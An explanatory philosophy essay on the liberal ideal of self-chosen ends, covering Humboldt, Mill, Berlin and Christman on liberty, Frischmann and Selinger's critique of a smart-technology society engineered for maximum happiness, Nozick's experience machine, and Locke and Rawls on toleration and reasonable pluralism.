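# The liberal ideal of self-chosen ends and a society engineered for happiness

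## What does it mean to choose one's own ends?

Liberalism is a family of political views that give individual freedom a central place and limit what governments, and in some versions also neighbours and churches, may impose on people. Most forms of liberalism hold that people should generally be free to set their own ends, with minimal interference. An end is something a person pursues for its own sake. The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger argue that a world run by smart technology to make everyone as happy as possible would violate this ideal of self-chosen ends. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as choosing an end, and on who or what can take the choice away.

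### Ends, means and conceptions of the good

Suppose an accountant gives up a well-paid job at forty and enters a monastery. For years he caught an early train to get to the office, worked there to earn a salary, and earned the salary to pay for a house and a comfortable old age. Each of these was a means to the next, but the chain has to stop at something he wanted for itself. That was his end, and in his case it was comfort. In the monastery he still uses means, such as getting up at five to be on time for prayers, but he uses them for a different end.

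Most people have several ends, and these conflict. A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living, and it ranks that person's ends. The accountant used to put comfort and professional standing near the top and religion lower. Now he puts God first, and he does not see giving up good wine as a loss he failed to prevent.

Having an end is different from choosing one. Another monk in the same house might have been six when his parents handed him over, and might never have seriously pictured any other life. He would have the same end as the accountant and might love it as much, but he would not have chosen it. The accountant knew another way of living, could have gone on with it, compared the two and decided. Choice is a matter of degree, since nobody picks ends without any influence, and the accountant too got his religion from someone. Choosing also doesn't require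 a change of direction. If the other monk spent a year outside at thirty, thought it over and came back, he would have chosen the end he started with.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, Isaiah Berlin argued that if people agreed on all ends, only questions of means would remain, and experts or machines could settle those as engineers or doctors settle technical disputes. On his account, political thought depends on disagreement about what to live for. He probably overstated the case, because people who share an end can still disagree over who should pay for reaching it. Still, how best to achieve comfort is a different kind of question from whether comfort is worth a life's effort, and experts on the first have no special authority on the second.

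### The ideal in Humboldt and Mill

Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian who later reformed his country's schools and served as a diplomat, wrote one of the earliest full statements of the ideal in 1791 and 1792. Only a few extracts appeared during his life. The book is known in English as *The Limits of State Action* or *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, the title of the 1854 translation. Five years after that translation, John Stuart Mill used a sentence from the book as the motto of his essay on liberty.

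Humboldt held that a state can aim either to promote its citizens' happiness or only to prevent evil. He wanted it only to protect people against foreign enemies and each other. Few liberals today would go as far as he did in rejecting state provision for "positive welfare", which included poor laws, state encouragement of farming and trade, and every other institution meant to raise the nation's physical well-being.

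Humboldt argued that state care makes people alike and accustoms them to wait for guidance. It also applies general measures to individuals who are too different for those measures to fit. Above all, he thought, whatever people do without free choice, or merely under instruction, stays foreign to them, and they do it with mechanical exactness. He connected this with the difference between ends and means. People regard what they do as more their own than what they possess, so a labourer who tends a garden is more truly its owner than the idler who enjoys the fruit. A state can consider only results, but much of the worth of an occupation lies in pursuing it for its own sake.

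He applied the same reasoning to happiness. He granted that a person's own feelings are the best sign of whether that person is enjoying life, but he thought a government that aimed only at enjoyment would treat people as less than they are. It would also miss the highest enjoyment, which people feel when they use their powers to the full and which lies close to the risk of misery.

Humboldt's case for a small state rests on a definite ideal of human life. In the chapter *Of the Individual Man*, he described the true end of man as the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers, which he said required freedom and a variety of situations.

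Mill gave the principle its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859), where he defined true freedom as "pursuing our own good in our own way", as long as we do not deprive others of their good or hinder their pursuit of it. He wrote that this requires, among other liberties, freedom of conscience, freedom to plan a life that suits one's own character, and freedom to join with others who consent.

Mill proposed what philosophers now call the harm principle: society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Nobody may compel him to do something "because it will make him happier", or because other people think it wise or right, though these are good reasons to argue with him, plead with him or try to persuade him. Mill meant the principle to cover public opinion as well as the law. Social pressure particularly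 worried him because it reaches further into the details of life than most laws do and leaves people fewer ways to escape.

Mill himself set limits on the harm principle. It applies only to people in the maturity of their faculties, so parents and the state may protect children from their own actions. He also excluded societies he considered backward, and accepted despotism over them if it improved them. Few of his admirers would now defend that exclusion. Adults also have duties that society may enforce, such as giving evidence in court, sharing in the common defence and, in some cases, saving a life.

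Deciding what counts as harm to others takes more judgement. Mill would punish nobody simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. If a man's extravagance leaves him unable to support his family, society may penalise him for failing in his duty to them, but not for the extravagance itself. By the same reasoning, a court could make the accountant support any young children he leaves behind, but it could not keep him out of the monastery just because his friends believe he is wasting his life. Mill admitted that private conduct often distresses or inconveniences other people, but he wanted society to bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom when the conduct breaks no specific duty and does not perceptibly hurt any identifiable person.

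Mill called a person's independence absolute in matters that concern only himself. The ideal of self-chosen ends is looser, because its wording includes "generally" and "minimal." Someone can hold it and still accept a seat belt law, which irritates some drivers but hardly affects the ends any of them live for.

### Two kinds of liberty

"Free to set their own ends" can mean two things, for which Berlin's terms, negative and positive liberty, are standard. Negative liberty is the area within which other people leave a person alone to act. Only human interference reduces it, so a man's inability to jump ten feet into the air does not make him unfree. Positive liberty is the extent to which a person is his own master and acts on his own purposes.

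The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, in its entry *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised 2026), illustrates the difference between negative and positive freedom with a driver on her way to buy cigarettes. She is free in the negative sense because no one forces her to take any turn and no roadblock stops her. But she is desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes, even though she will miss an appointment she cares about and would gladly be rid of the craving. She is not free in the positive sense because her craving controls where she drives.

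Choosing one's own ends takes both kinds of liberty. Suppose a government closes all monasteries the week before the accountant arrives. He has made his own decision, but the government has stopped him from acting on it. Suppose instead that the monasteries stay open, but a recruiter works on him for a year with lies and drugs until he can want nothing else. No one stops him from entering, yet it would be odd to say that he chose his end, because the recruiter chose it for him.

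Philosophers usually class Humboldt and Mill as defenders of negative liberty, since both wanted to limit the state's power. But both also compared a person to a plant that must grow from within, which suggests positive liberty at least as strongly. Mill wrote that a person whose desires and impulses are not his own has no more character than a steam engine. He described people so used to conforming that it no longer occurs to them to want anything except what is customary. No law restrains these people, but they have no inclinations of their own, which Mill counted among the chief dangers of his time.

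Some liberals distrust positive liberty because rulers can claim to know what a person's "real" self wants and coerce the actual person in its name, which was Berlin's great worry. The philosopher John Christman has proposed a version that avoids this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarises it, whether a desire is free depends on how the person came to have it, not on its content. In the entry's example, a Muslim woman follows the fundamentalist doctrines of her family. She is unfree if indoctrination or deceit produced her wish to conform, and free if she knew of other reasonable options, could really have taken them, and weighed them rationally. In either case, forcing her to live differently could not make her freer. On this view, one can ask whether people's ends are their own without drawing up a list of correct ends.

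Christman's version still leaves some conflict between the two liberties. A state that wanted people to form their desires in this way might use taxes to subsidise unusual activities and keep options open. Some liberals would object that taxpayers might have preferred to spend the money on something else.

The American legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum suggested in 1967 that there is only one concept of freedom, with three parts: an agent, the constraints the agent is free from, and what the agent is free to do or become. In these terms, the liberal ideal is that an adult should be free from other people's obstruction and manipulation to set and pursue his or her own ends.

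### Liberal and democratic

The phrase "liberal democratic" joins two principles that can conflict: a liberal one that limits what anyone may impose on anyone else, and a democratic one about who decides. Humboldt separated the two. He thought the true purpose of political design was to settle how far government should reach, and that choosing rulers was only a means to that end. Berlin later drew the same distinction between the question "Who governs me?" and the question of how far government interferes with me.

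If nine hundred of a town's thousand voters vote to close a monastery because they find it gloomy, the procedure is democratic but the result is illiberal. A prince who rules without elections but leaves the monks alone is the reverse case, and Berlin thought such a liberal-minded despot perfectly conceivable. Mill had the first kind of case in mind when he wrote that "self-government" in practice means the government of each by all the rest. Humboldt went further, arguing that a state which pursues its citizens' positive welfare needs the consent of every one of them, which a majority vote cannot supply. Dissenters could in principle leave, but he considered that almost impossible in practice.

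In real politics the two principles support each other more than these examples suggest. Berlin allowed that self-government may, on the whole, protect civil liberties better than other systems. Some philosophers, above all Philip Pettit, deny that the prince's subjects are free at all, because he could interfere with them whenever he liked. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry leaves open whether this is a separate concept of freedom or a good argument for protecting negative liberty through democratic institutions. Either way, the ideal of self-chosen ends belongs on the liberal side, because it limits majorities as much as princes.

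### Happiness and the powers of the state

In philosophy, hedonism is a theory of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person who lives it. It is the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. Pleasure here includes quiet contentment, so a hedonist can accept that a monk's life is good for him if he is happy in the monastery. But to the hedonist, prayer does the monk good only through the enjoyment he gets from it.

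Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the right act or institution is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone affected. A person can accept hedonism but reject this theory of right action, for instance by holding that it is wrong to break a promise even when breaking it would slightly increase the world's pleasure.

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. Peter Suber, in *Paternalism* (1999), says it is controversial because it combines a benevolent end with coercive means. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Paternalism* (2002, revised 2017) defines it more narrowly, as interference against the person's will. Yet one of the entry's own examples is a physician who withholds information from a patient, who may never learn that there was anything to resist. "Without consent" fits such cases better, and it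 also covers arrangements that influence people without their noticing. Richard Arneson, in *Paternalism* (1998), distinguishes a soft form of the doctrine, which holds that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. A soft paternalist would stop someone from drinking from a mislabeled bottle but would not stop a well-informed drinker.

Neutrality is the principle that the state should not favour one conception of the good over another. A neutral state can still forbid theft, because its reason is the victim's loss, not a judgement that thieves live badly. Perfectionism is the view that the state may promote ways of life because they are good. A perfectionist government might fund opera houses because art improves lives, without forcing anyone to attend. Liberals disagree about which view to accept. A state that adopted pleasure as its official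 measure of a good life, and built its institutions to match, would have given up neutrality.

A hedonist can still be a liberal about other people's lives. Suppose the accountant's sister believes that pleasure is the only thing good for anybody. She thinks her brother has chosen badly and tells him so at every visit, but she would vote against any law to keep him out of the monastery. Her views are consistent because her hedonism is about what is good for him, while her liberalism is about what others may force on him. They would be even easier to reconcile if she merely made pleasure her own end and had no theory about what is good for her brother.

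Her position becomes harder to hold if she is also a hedonistic utilitarian. Arneson gives two arguments that liberals use against paternalism. The first is that people have a right of autonomy that paternalism violates whatever its results. If the sister treats that right as basic, she has accepted a limit that does not come from pleasure and is no longer a strict utilitarian. The second is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than refusing it altogether. If she relies on this argument, her opposition depends on facts about what makes people happy, and she would have to drop it if those facts changed.

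Mill faced the same difficulty. He declined to argue from abstract right and took utility as the final test in ethics, but he meant utility "in the largest sense", based on the permanent interests of people as beings who can improve. The contemporary philosopher Gerald Dworkin doubts that utilitarianism can support Mill's nearly absolute ban on paternalism. He also considers another argument in Mill, that paternalism is wrong because it is incompatible with autonomy and with the value of free choice itself.

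## What is the happiness machine society, and what is the charge against it?

A hedonist can hold an opinion about what is good for her neighbours without interfering in their lives. In *Utopia?*, Frischmann and Selinger (2016) imagined a society that builds this opinion into everyone's surroundings. They adapted an older thought experiment about a single person's choice.

### Nozick's experience machine

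*The Experience Machine*, a short passage in the American philosopher Robert Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a device that gives people any experience they like. Neuropsychologists stimulate a man's brain while he floats in a tank, so that he thinks and feels he is writing a great novel or making a friend. He chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and comes out briefly between them to choose again. While inside, he doesn't know he is in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs him to stay outside and help. Nozick asked whether the reader would plug in for life.

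Nozick was arguing against hedonism. If hedonism is true, the tank offers a better life than almost anyone has, and there is no reason to stay out of it. Nozick thought most of us would stay out, for three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything human beings can construct. In the tank, the accountant who became a monk could experience forty years of prayer and all the peace it brought him, but he would never have prayed, so by his own standards he would have missed what he entered the monastery for.

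Nozick then tried to fix the device by adding a transformation machine, which makes people into the sort of person they would like to be, and a result machine, which produces in the world whatever results they would have produced. He still objected to the machines' "living of our lives for us". In *The Examined Life* (1989), he considered a tank in which everyone shares one coordinated illusion, which he thought less objectionable than a private one, though still objectionable. He also remarked that a person on the machine would not choose anything freely, and that free choice is one of the things people want to be real.

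The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes two readings of the case. On the first, most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality is good in itself. That does not follow, since most people also value wealth and may be wrong to. The better reading is an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality because it is worth caring about. But a different explanation can be better, such as attachment to whatever life one already has, and some surveys support that explanation.

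Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would show only that pleasure is not the whole of a person's own good, and would leave open what anyone may impose on others.

### A machine without a plug

Frischmann and Selinger describe a version of the experience machine that nobody has to plug into, because it is the whole human environment. They call it Experience Machine n.0, and they developed the idea in *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018) and in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020), which adapts a chapter of that book.

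Frischmann and Selinger point out that the plug in Nozick's story limited the decision to one person and one life, so questions of paternalism and social engineering never came up. The plug also implied at least two worlds, one on the machine and one off it, which a person could compare before deciding. Without it, there is one world for everybody, including people not yet born. Readers must now decide whether to build the machine, as if they had authority over the whole Earth.

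The paper stipulates that the happiness machine gives every human being maximum happiness, measured moment by moment and added up over a lifetime, at minimal social cost. It says the argument would be the same with pleasure or some other agreeable state of mind in place of happiness, and it acknowledges that the machine sounds very good.

Without the tank, some of Nozick's complaints are weaker. People in this society could eat real bread and have real neighbours, so they would keep some of the contact with reality that he valued. But they would not really choose, which is Frischmann and Selinger's main objection. They fear "engineered determinism", in which systems that some people have built determine in advance what others want and do.

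To show that people care about this, Frischmann and Selinger alter Nozick's case so that life on the machine feels exactly like life off it. A hedonist should be willing to let a coin toss decide between the two. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that most people would refuse the toss and stay off the machine because they value free will, or at least the belief that they have it. This is a guess about readers, and even if it is right, people could just as easily refuse because they want real friends.

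### How it would work

The system would consist of networks of sensors in people's surroundings, on their clothes and inside their bodies, connected to software that acts on the data automatically. Frischmann and Selinger expect it to grow out of smart phones, cars, homes and power grids once these connect with one another everywhere. Human engineers design it for a goal that people have picked, and it doesn't require a conscious or rebellious machine.

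The problem starts with the goal of maximum happiness at minimal cost. A system with that goal must look for savings, and people take a lot of resources to sustain. Even walking takes attention. Max Pfeiffer, a researcher at the University of Hanover, steered students through a park by sending electric current into a leg muscle, which turned them left or right. He hoped to free pedestrians from staring at the maps on their phones, but most of his volunteers wanted to use the freed attention to check their email. Frischmann and Selinger grant that such a device seems to respect the autonomy of someone who has chosen the destination. They object to the reasoning behind it, which treats bodily effort as something to eliminate and applies equally to mental effort.

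Deciding takes time, and people often decide badly. To find out what they like, they have to try things they turn out to dislike. Dealing with other people brings misunderstandings and delays. An optimising system would cut all of this wherever it could produce the same happiness with less effort. It might detect the accountant's restlessness at thirty-eight from how he slept and what he bought, and adjust his work, the company he kept or his mood until the restlessness passed. He would stay at the office and be as happy as he would have been as a monk.

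Frischmann defended some of this apparent waste in Scientific American's *Algorithm and Blues*, observing that a queue at a grocery checkout gives shoppers time to talk to each other or reconsider a purchase. He is probably right about queues, but a system that measured happiness well would keep any queue that made people happier on balance. The example is therefore a stronger objection to crude optimisers than to hedonism.

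The worry about tastes is harder to answer. Happiness depends on what people want and believe as well as on what they get, and the system controls the conditions in which wants and beliefs form. Changing what people want or believe will often be easier than changing what they get. The system could raise a child to like whatever is easy to supply, and it would then be providing her ends as well as the means to them.

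### Coase, Taylor and the wish to remove friction

Frischmann and Selinger trace the goal of this society to three twentieth-century thinkers, the last of whom is Nozick. The economist Ronald Coase imagined a world in which bargaining costs nothing, so who owns what at the start does not affect efficiency. Suppose quiet nights are worth 50 to a doctor, and baking at night is worth 30 to the baker next door. The nights will be quiet whether the law favors the doctor or the baker. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the baker stops, because the doctor would want at least 50 to allow the noise and baking is worth only 30 to the baker. If the baker has a right to make noise, the doctor pays him between 30 and 50 to stop.

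Coase used this frictionless world as a baseline for comparing real institutions. Other economists, including George Stigler, treated it as a goal. Frischmann and Selinger extend the idea of a transaction cost to the effort involved in almost any human interaction, including a person's struggle with himself over saving for retirement.

Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, studied factory tasks in minute detail and used the data to prescribe how workers should do them. Managers who followed him redesigned the physical and social surroundings of the work. Their factories therefore produced machine-like people as well as goods, as critics complained at the time. Frischmann and Selinger think the method could spread beyond the factory, since driving, exercise and looking after children also take time and attention. If smart systems managed all of these, people would have little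 left to do except enjoy themselves, and Nozick's experience machine would supply the enjoyment.

This intellectual lineage is loose. Coase did not hold the ideal that carries his name, Nozick described his machine to reject it, and Frischmann and Selinger concede that they may be grouping several different influences under Coase's name. The lineage helps explain why a happiness machine might appeal to people trained to remove waste, but it is weak evidence that anyone is building one.

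### Cheap bliss

According to *Re-Engineering Humanity*, the system would give people "cheap bliss". People adapt to their conditions, and how happy they feel depends partly on what they expected, so Frischmann and Selinger argue that the cheapest way to make billions of people happy is to make them expect very little.

A crude formula shows how this works. Let happiness be what a person gets minus what he expects:

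happiness = supply − expectation

Someone who expects 70 and gets 80 has a happiness of 10, and so does someone who expects 10 and gets 20. If every unit costs the same to supply, supplying the second person costs a quarter as much. The system saves 60 units on him, which is a net gain if lowering his expectations costs less than that.

The target is also ambiguous in this example. A system that put happiness first, with no upper limit on how happy a person can be, would lower his expectations to 10 and keep supplying 80, making his happiness 70. Bliss becomes cheap only if there is a limit to how much of it people can feel, or if the system gives up some happiness to save money. Frischmann and Selinger write of making people "perfectly happy", which suggests an upper limit. On any of these readings, lowering expectations helps the system meet its target. But it can't prevent all unhappiness,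 since some things, such as a toothache, hurt however little a person expects.

Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and Frischmann and Selinger allow that the machine might do better still by producing a world of happy sages. Learning to enjoy philosophy or difficult music takes time and effort, but the system would provide the lessons if they produced enough extra pleasure. Frischmann and Selinger say that nobody can know how the optimisation would turn out, and that their case doesn't depend on it, because the system decides what to cultivate in people in every version. This is a larger concession than it may seem, because shallow pleasure is what makes the machine society repellent, and a sound charge against that society must also apply to the version with happy sages.

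### The charge

The charge itself takes up only a few sentences in Frischmann and Selinger. Set out in steps, with the questions that bear on each, it runs as follows:

1. People should generally be free to set their own ends, with minimal interference. Since the ideal allows exceptions, one has to ask whether enough happiness could justify making one here. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher to whom they put the case, was inclined to think it could.
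2. Commitment to this ideal has proved the best way for diverse people to live together, to try out different ways of living, and to learn over time which ways are good. This makes two claims about the world. One can doubt that people who disagree about the good life need this much freedom to live in peace. One can also doubt that they need to experiment for themselves, if a machine could find out the same things from data.
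3. A world that makes it very hard or impossible to opt out of the machine interferes too strongly with people's capacity to set their own ends. This is open to question if people accept the machine one by one or vote for it, and again if their upbringing has shaped them to want it.
4. Such interference is morally wrong, and people should resist it politically. Frischmann and Selinger support this with a comparison to a compulsory state religion, which stands or falls with the likeness between the two. It also matters what people should resist, since the fault might lie in the goal of happiness or in rule by machines.

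The charge depends mostly on whether people can opt out. It does not apply to people who spend their evenings on pleasant machines, or to a town that fills itself with sensors but lets its residents move away. Frischmann and Selinger ask for a "freedom to be off", the ability to live and develop outside such systems. If the machine society left that possible in practice, step 3 would fail. But a system that works by connecting everything has little room for people who stay unconnected.

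The conclusion also depends on the alternatives. In a footnote, Frischmann and Selinger consider a choice between building the machine and keeping the present world exactly as it is, with all its misery. They admit that this choice might be very difficult, because the machine could give billions of people longer and happier lives. They answer that people can build much better worlds than either. That is surely true, but it means that the charge is strongest when the alternative to the machine society is a decent free society. Someone who expects a great many people to remain wretched under freedom will find step 4 less obvious.

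The phrase "too strongly" also needs scrutiny. Every society shapes its members' ends to some degree, and Frischmann and Selinger agree that past generations engineered even their readers' dislike of the machine. Their objection therefore depends on a difference of degree large enough to matter. Such a difference is plausible, because ordinary influences usually pull in several directions and leave gaps between them, whereas a single connected system working towards one goal would leave very few.

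### Is the scenario too unrealistic?

According to Frischmann and Selinger's summary, the economist Richard Layard and the philosopher Joseph Mendola both object that Nozick's original case is wildly unrealistic and that its strange gadgetry plays on the fear of the unfamiliar. Philosophers use the term "intuition pump" for a story that draws out a reaction without giving a reason for it. The complaint has some merit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people asked about the tank worry that it will break down or that their families will miss them, although they are told to set such things aside.

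Nozick had replied in advance that feasibility did not matter, because he had designed the case only to test whether anything matters besides how life feels from the inside. Frischmann and Selinger add that technology has made such devices reasonably familiar, and that the gadgetry explains people's preferences no better than the view that reality matters to them does.

*Utopia?* anticipates the same objection to its own machine and calls it fair but easy to overstate. It says the scenario is meant to start people thinking, not to serve as a proof or an experiment. But the paper uses the scenario for two purposes, and the objection affects them differently. As a test of principle, the machine society can be as fantastic as one likes, because anyone who believes that maximum happiness justifies any arrangement ought to be able to say so about an imaginary one. The scenario has to be at least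 roughly realistic, though, if it is to warn us about where present society is heading. The paper includes a scene from an unpublished novel in which, by 2025, a Google headset moves its wearers' bodies through the streets. The scene was fiction, and 2025 passed without any such product. The paper's more cautious claim, that people can gradually lose much of what matters without ever reaching the final state, holds up better.

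### How it could arrive, and who would build it

Frischmann and Selinger name four routes to the machine society: a slippery slope, engineered complacency, the sum of trillions of perfectly rational choices, and the spread of smart management systems that aim for maximum happiness at minimal cost. The routes overlap, and any of the first three could lead to the fourth. In a note, they add that the process may resemble a tragedy of the commons, in which people each gain from using a shared resource but together ruin it.

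Many philosophers treat slippery slope arguments as fallacies, and the economist Richard Thaler has mocked them as a phobia. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a good one specifies a plausible mechanism for each slip and explains why it deserves attention. Their best example is satellite navigation. Drivers accepted it because it helped them find their way, and this made it normal for devices to record where people are. Apps that show friends one another's location then met less resistance than they would have if they had come first. Frischmann and Selinger also imagine a school whose pupils have worn fitness watches for a few years. When the school board proposes sensors that monitor brain activity to check whether children are paying attention, parents find this easier to accept than they would have before the watches.

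Adam Riggio (2018), in *Humanity's Halting Problem*, a largely sympathetic review of the book, wanted them to drop the phrase "slippery slope". He called it a textbook fallacy that treats distinct actions as one. That seems unfair to the navigation example, where they keep the actions separate and explain how one led to the next. His stronger complaint is that the image of a slope makes people picture themselves stumbling towards an inevitable end, and hides the companies that act and the owners who profit. He preferred to speak of a path of least resistance, which companies build on purpose. They make daily tasks easier, extend their tools to whole populations through deals with governments and schools, and then make money from the resulting habits and data.

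Frischmann and Selinger give him some grounds for this. In a footnote to the 2020 chapter, they write that they do not mean to blame any master planner, and that governments as well as companies might build the machine. But in *Algorithm and Blues*, Frischmann says that powerful investors are pursuing the vision, and that nobody will offer the public a plug or a vote.

The dispute matters to the charge because, on Berlin's account, only human interference reduces negative liberty. If the machine society emerged gradually without anyone imposing it, a liberal who cared only about negative liberty would struggle to say who had wronged whom. In Riggio's version, there is someone to accuse, though the charge may not need a single culprit. *Utopia?* points out that past decisions to build for the car have left many Americans unable to walk or cycle to work. Many people made those decisions separately,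 and most of them probably weren't opposed to walking.

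## Why leave ends to individuals when people disagree about the good life?

Frischmann and Selinger's first reason for the ideal of self-chosen ends is that it lets people with different views of the good life live together. Europeans first developed this argument about religion, after more than a century of wars and persecutions.

### Locke on force and belief

The English philosopher John Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (published 1689) in Holland in 1685. Louis XIV had just revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given French Protestants a measure of toleration, and thousands of them were fleeing. Mark Goldie explains in *Locke on Religious Toleration* (2010) that persecution in this period rested on arguments as well as bigotry. Its defenders argued that dissenters endangered the state, divided a church that should be united, and held errors that put their own souls and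 their neighbours' at risk. Locke was therefore arguing partly against paternalists, who believed that a magistrate who used fines to force a man into the right church was helping him.

Locke argued that the state exists to protect life, liberty, health and property, and that a church is a voluntary society that people should be as free to leave as to join. He gave three arguments for keeping the magistrate, his word for whoever holds civil power, out of the care of souls.

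The first argument is that nobody has given the magistrate authority over people's faith. God has not, and the people cannot, because no one can let someone else choose his faith and then believe on command. The second is that a magistrate has only outward force, while true religion consists in the inward persuasion of the mind. A magistrate may argue with a man about religion, as anyone may. But the penalties that only a magistrate can impose, such as prison, can make the man attend a service without making him believe what he hears there.

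The third argument applies even if, contrary to the second, penalties could change minds. They would still not lead more people to heaven, because princes disagree about religion. At most one country would have the true faith, and people everywhere else would have to follow their rulers to damnation, so eternal happiness or misery would depend on where a person was born.

The second argument is the famous one, but it faces a serious objection. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied that force works indirectly, because most people inherit their beliefs without examining them and a penalty can make them consider reasons they would otherwise ignore. Goldie compares this with removing someone from a cult. He reports that some modern interpreters think Locke never found a convincing answer, though Locke wrote three more letters on toleration, the last unfinished.

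Locke's third argument is that if rulers may enforce religious truth, each will enforce what he takes to be the truth, and the people who suffer will be the weak rather than the mistaken. Goldie calls this the "Alpine argument", because what counts as religious truth changes when one crosses the Alps. The argument does not depend on the psychology of belief. Eric Mack, in *Locke on Toleration*, reads Locke as showing that no individual would rationally authorise a magistrate to use force on him in religious matters. On that reading, the psychology of belief is only one of several reasons to refuse.

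Locke's toleration covered Muslims, Jews and pagans but not atheists, whom he did not trust to keep their promises. He wanted the state to stay out of worship and doctrine, but not out of morals. His main distinction was between this world and the next, and he made the state responsible for worldly interests, including health and freedom from bodily pain. A scheme to make people happy on earth would also concern worldly interests, so extending his case from religion to ends in general takes a further argument.

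### Why free people go on disagreeing

The American philosopher John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded edition 2005) how people with irreconcilable views, including those who take a church or a sacred text as their authority, could all support the same constitutional democracy.

Rawls called such views comprehensive doctrines. A comprehensive doctrine covers what is valuable in life (a conception of the good) and what sort of character to have, and it guides much of a person's conduct. It need not be religious, and one of his standard examples is utilitarianism.

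Rawls started from what he called the fact of reasonable pluralism: under free institutions, reasonable people come to hold, and continue to hold, many conflicting comprehensive doctrines. Reasonable people, in his sense, offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them even when they would gain by breaking them, provided others do the same. They also accept that people who think carefully and honestly will often reach different conclusions.

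Rawls explained this disagreement by the burdens of judgment, the ordinary obstacles to judging well. Selfishness and stupidity also cause disagreement, but he wanted an explanation that would hold without them. He listed five burdens, and all of them would arise if the accountant and his hedonist sister discussed whether the monastery is a good life for him. The evidence is mixed, since some monks flourish and others leave in despair. The siblings agree that companionship and solitude both matter, but they weigh them differently. "A good life" is a vague phrase with hard cases. If she has spent twenty years nursing and he has spent them in an office, their experience will affect how they judge everything else. Finally, there are different kinds of reasons on each side, and it is hard to combine them into one verdict. The siblings could therefore still disagree after talking it through, without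 either being foolish. Rawls did not conclude that there is no truth in such matters, and one of the siblings may well be right.

Rawls's next claim, which he called the fact of oppression, bears most directly on the machine society. He argued that a society can maintain a shared allegiance to one comprehensive doctrine only through the oppressive use of state power, which brings official crimes and cruelty and then corrupts religion, philosophy and science. His main example was the Inquisition in medieval Europe. He thought it was no accident, because shared Catholic belief could not have lasted without the suppression of heresy. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he applied the claim to secular doctrines, arguing that keeping a whole society loyal to utilitarianism, or to Kant's or Mill's moral philosophy, would also take oppressive state power. He thought this was as true of a comprehensive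 version of his own liberalism as of the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther.

If free institutions always produce disagreement, as reasonable pluralism holds, then a society without disagreement does not have free institutions. But it does not follow that unity requires cruelty. Rawls based that claim on history, and for most of that history rulers who wanted agreement had few ways to get it besides imprisonment, censorship and execution.

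### Agreement without a shared doctrine

Rawls thought that people who cannot agree on a comprehensive doctrine can still agree on a political conception of justice. This is a set of moral principles that applies only to society's main institutions and draws on ideas familiar in a democracy, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. When people support the same political conception for reasons drawn from their different doctrines, they form an overlapping consensus.

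In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls described a model case with three views. The first is a religious doctrine that itself leads to a principle of toleration and so to the basic liberties. The second is a moral philosophy, such as Kant's or Mill's, from which those liberties follow. People who hold the third view have no wider system but think political values such as liberty and fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

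A truce can look like an overlapping consensus from the outside. Rawls called such a truce a modus vivendi and compared it to a treaty that two hostile states keep only as long as neither would gain by breaking it. The difference becomes clear when one side grows stronger. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so any toleration between them would end once either side could win. Members of an overlapping consensus would keep supporting everyone's liberties even if their own group became dominant.

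Rawls doubted that utilitarians could pass this test, because their principle does not rule out restricting some people's basic liberties when that would most increase total welfare. He hoped they could still support those liberties as a means to the greatest welfare. But that support would last only as long as liberty was the best means available, and a working happiness machine might be a better one.

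People are born into a political society, normally leave it only by dying, and are bound by its laws whether they agree or not. In a democracy, political power also belongs to all citizens equally. Rawls concluded that its use is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could endorse as reasonable people. A doctrine can fail this test and still be true. Rawls considered the teaching that there is no salvation outside the Church, which Pope Boniface VIII declared in 1302. He did not call it false, but said it was unreasonable to enforce it on people who will certainly disagree. By the same reasoning, even if hedonism were the correct theory of well-being, the builders of a happiness machine would have no right to impose it.

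This demand covers more than the fact of oppression, which concerns what people believe. A happiness machine might serve a hedonistic goal without converting anyone to hedonism, and it might let monks keep praying if prayer kept them happy. Its builders would still be using power over the monks for a purpose the monks reject.

Gerald Gaus argued in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* that free people disagree as reasonably about most political questions as they do about religion and the good life, so a state that acts on Rawls's conception of justice also oppresses some of them. Rawls accepted part of this. He left most laws to voting and hoped for agreement only on the essentials, though it is doubtful that people could reach even that. Still, the objection does little to support the machine's builders, because their plan would meet at least as much reasonable disagreement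 as a bill of rights does.

### Toleration as a truce

Other critics think toleration has only ever been a truce among groups of roughly equal strength, and that it lapses when one side can win. The history Goldie tells contains plenty of examples they could cite. English Presbyterians suffered under the bishops' church, then loudly demanded during the Civil Wars that the radical Puritan sects be suppressed. The Edict of Nantes helped end a civil war in 1598. By the time Louis XIV revoked it, French Protestants had long since lost their fortified towns.

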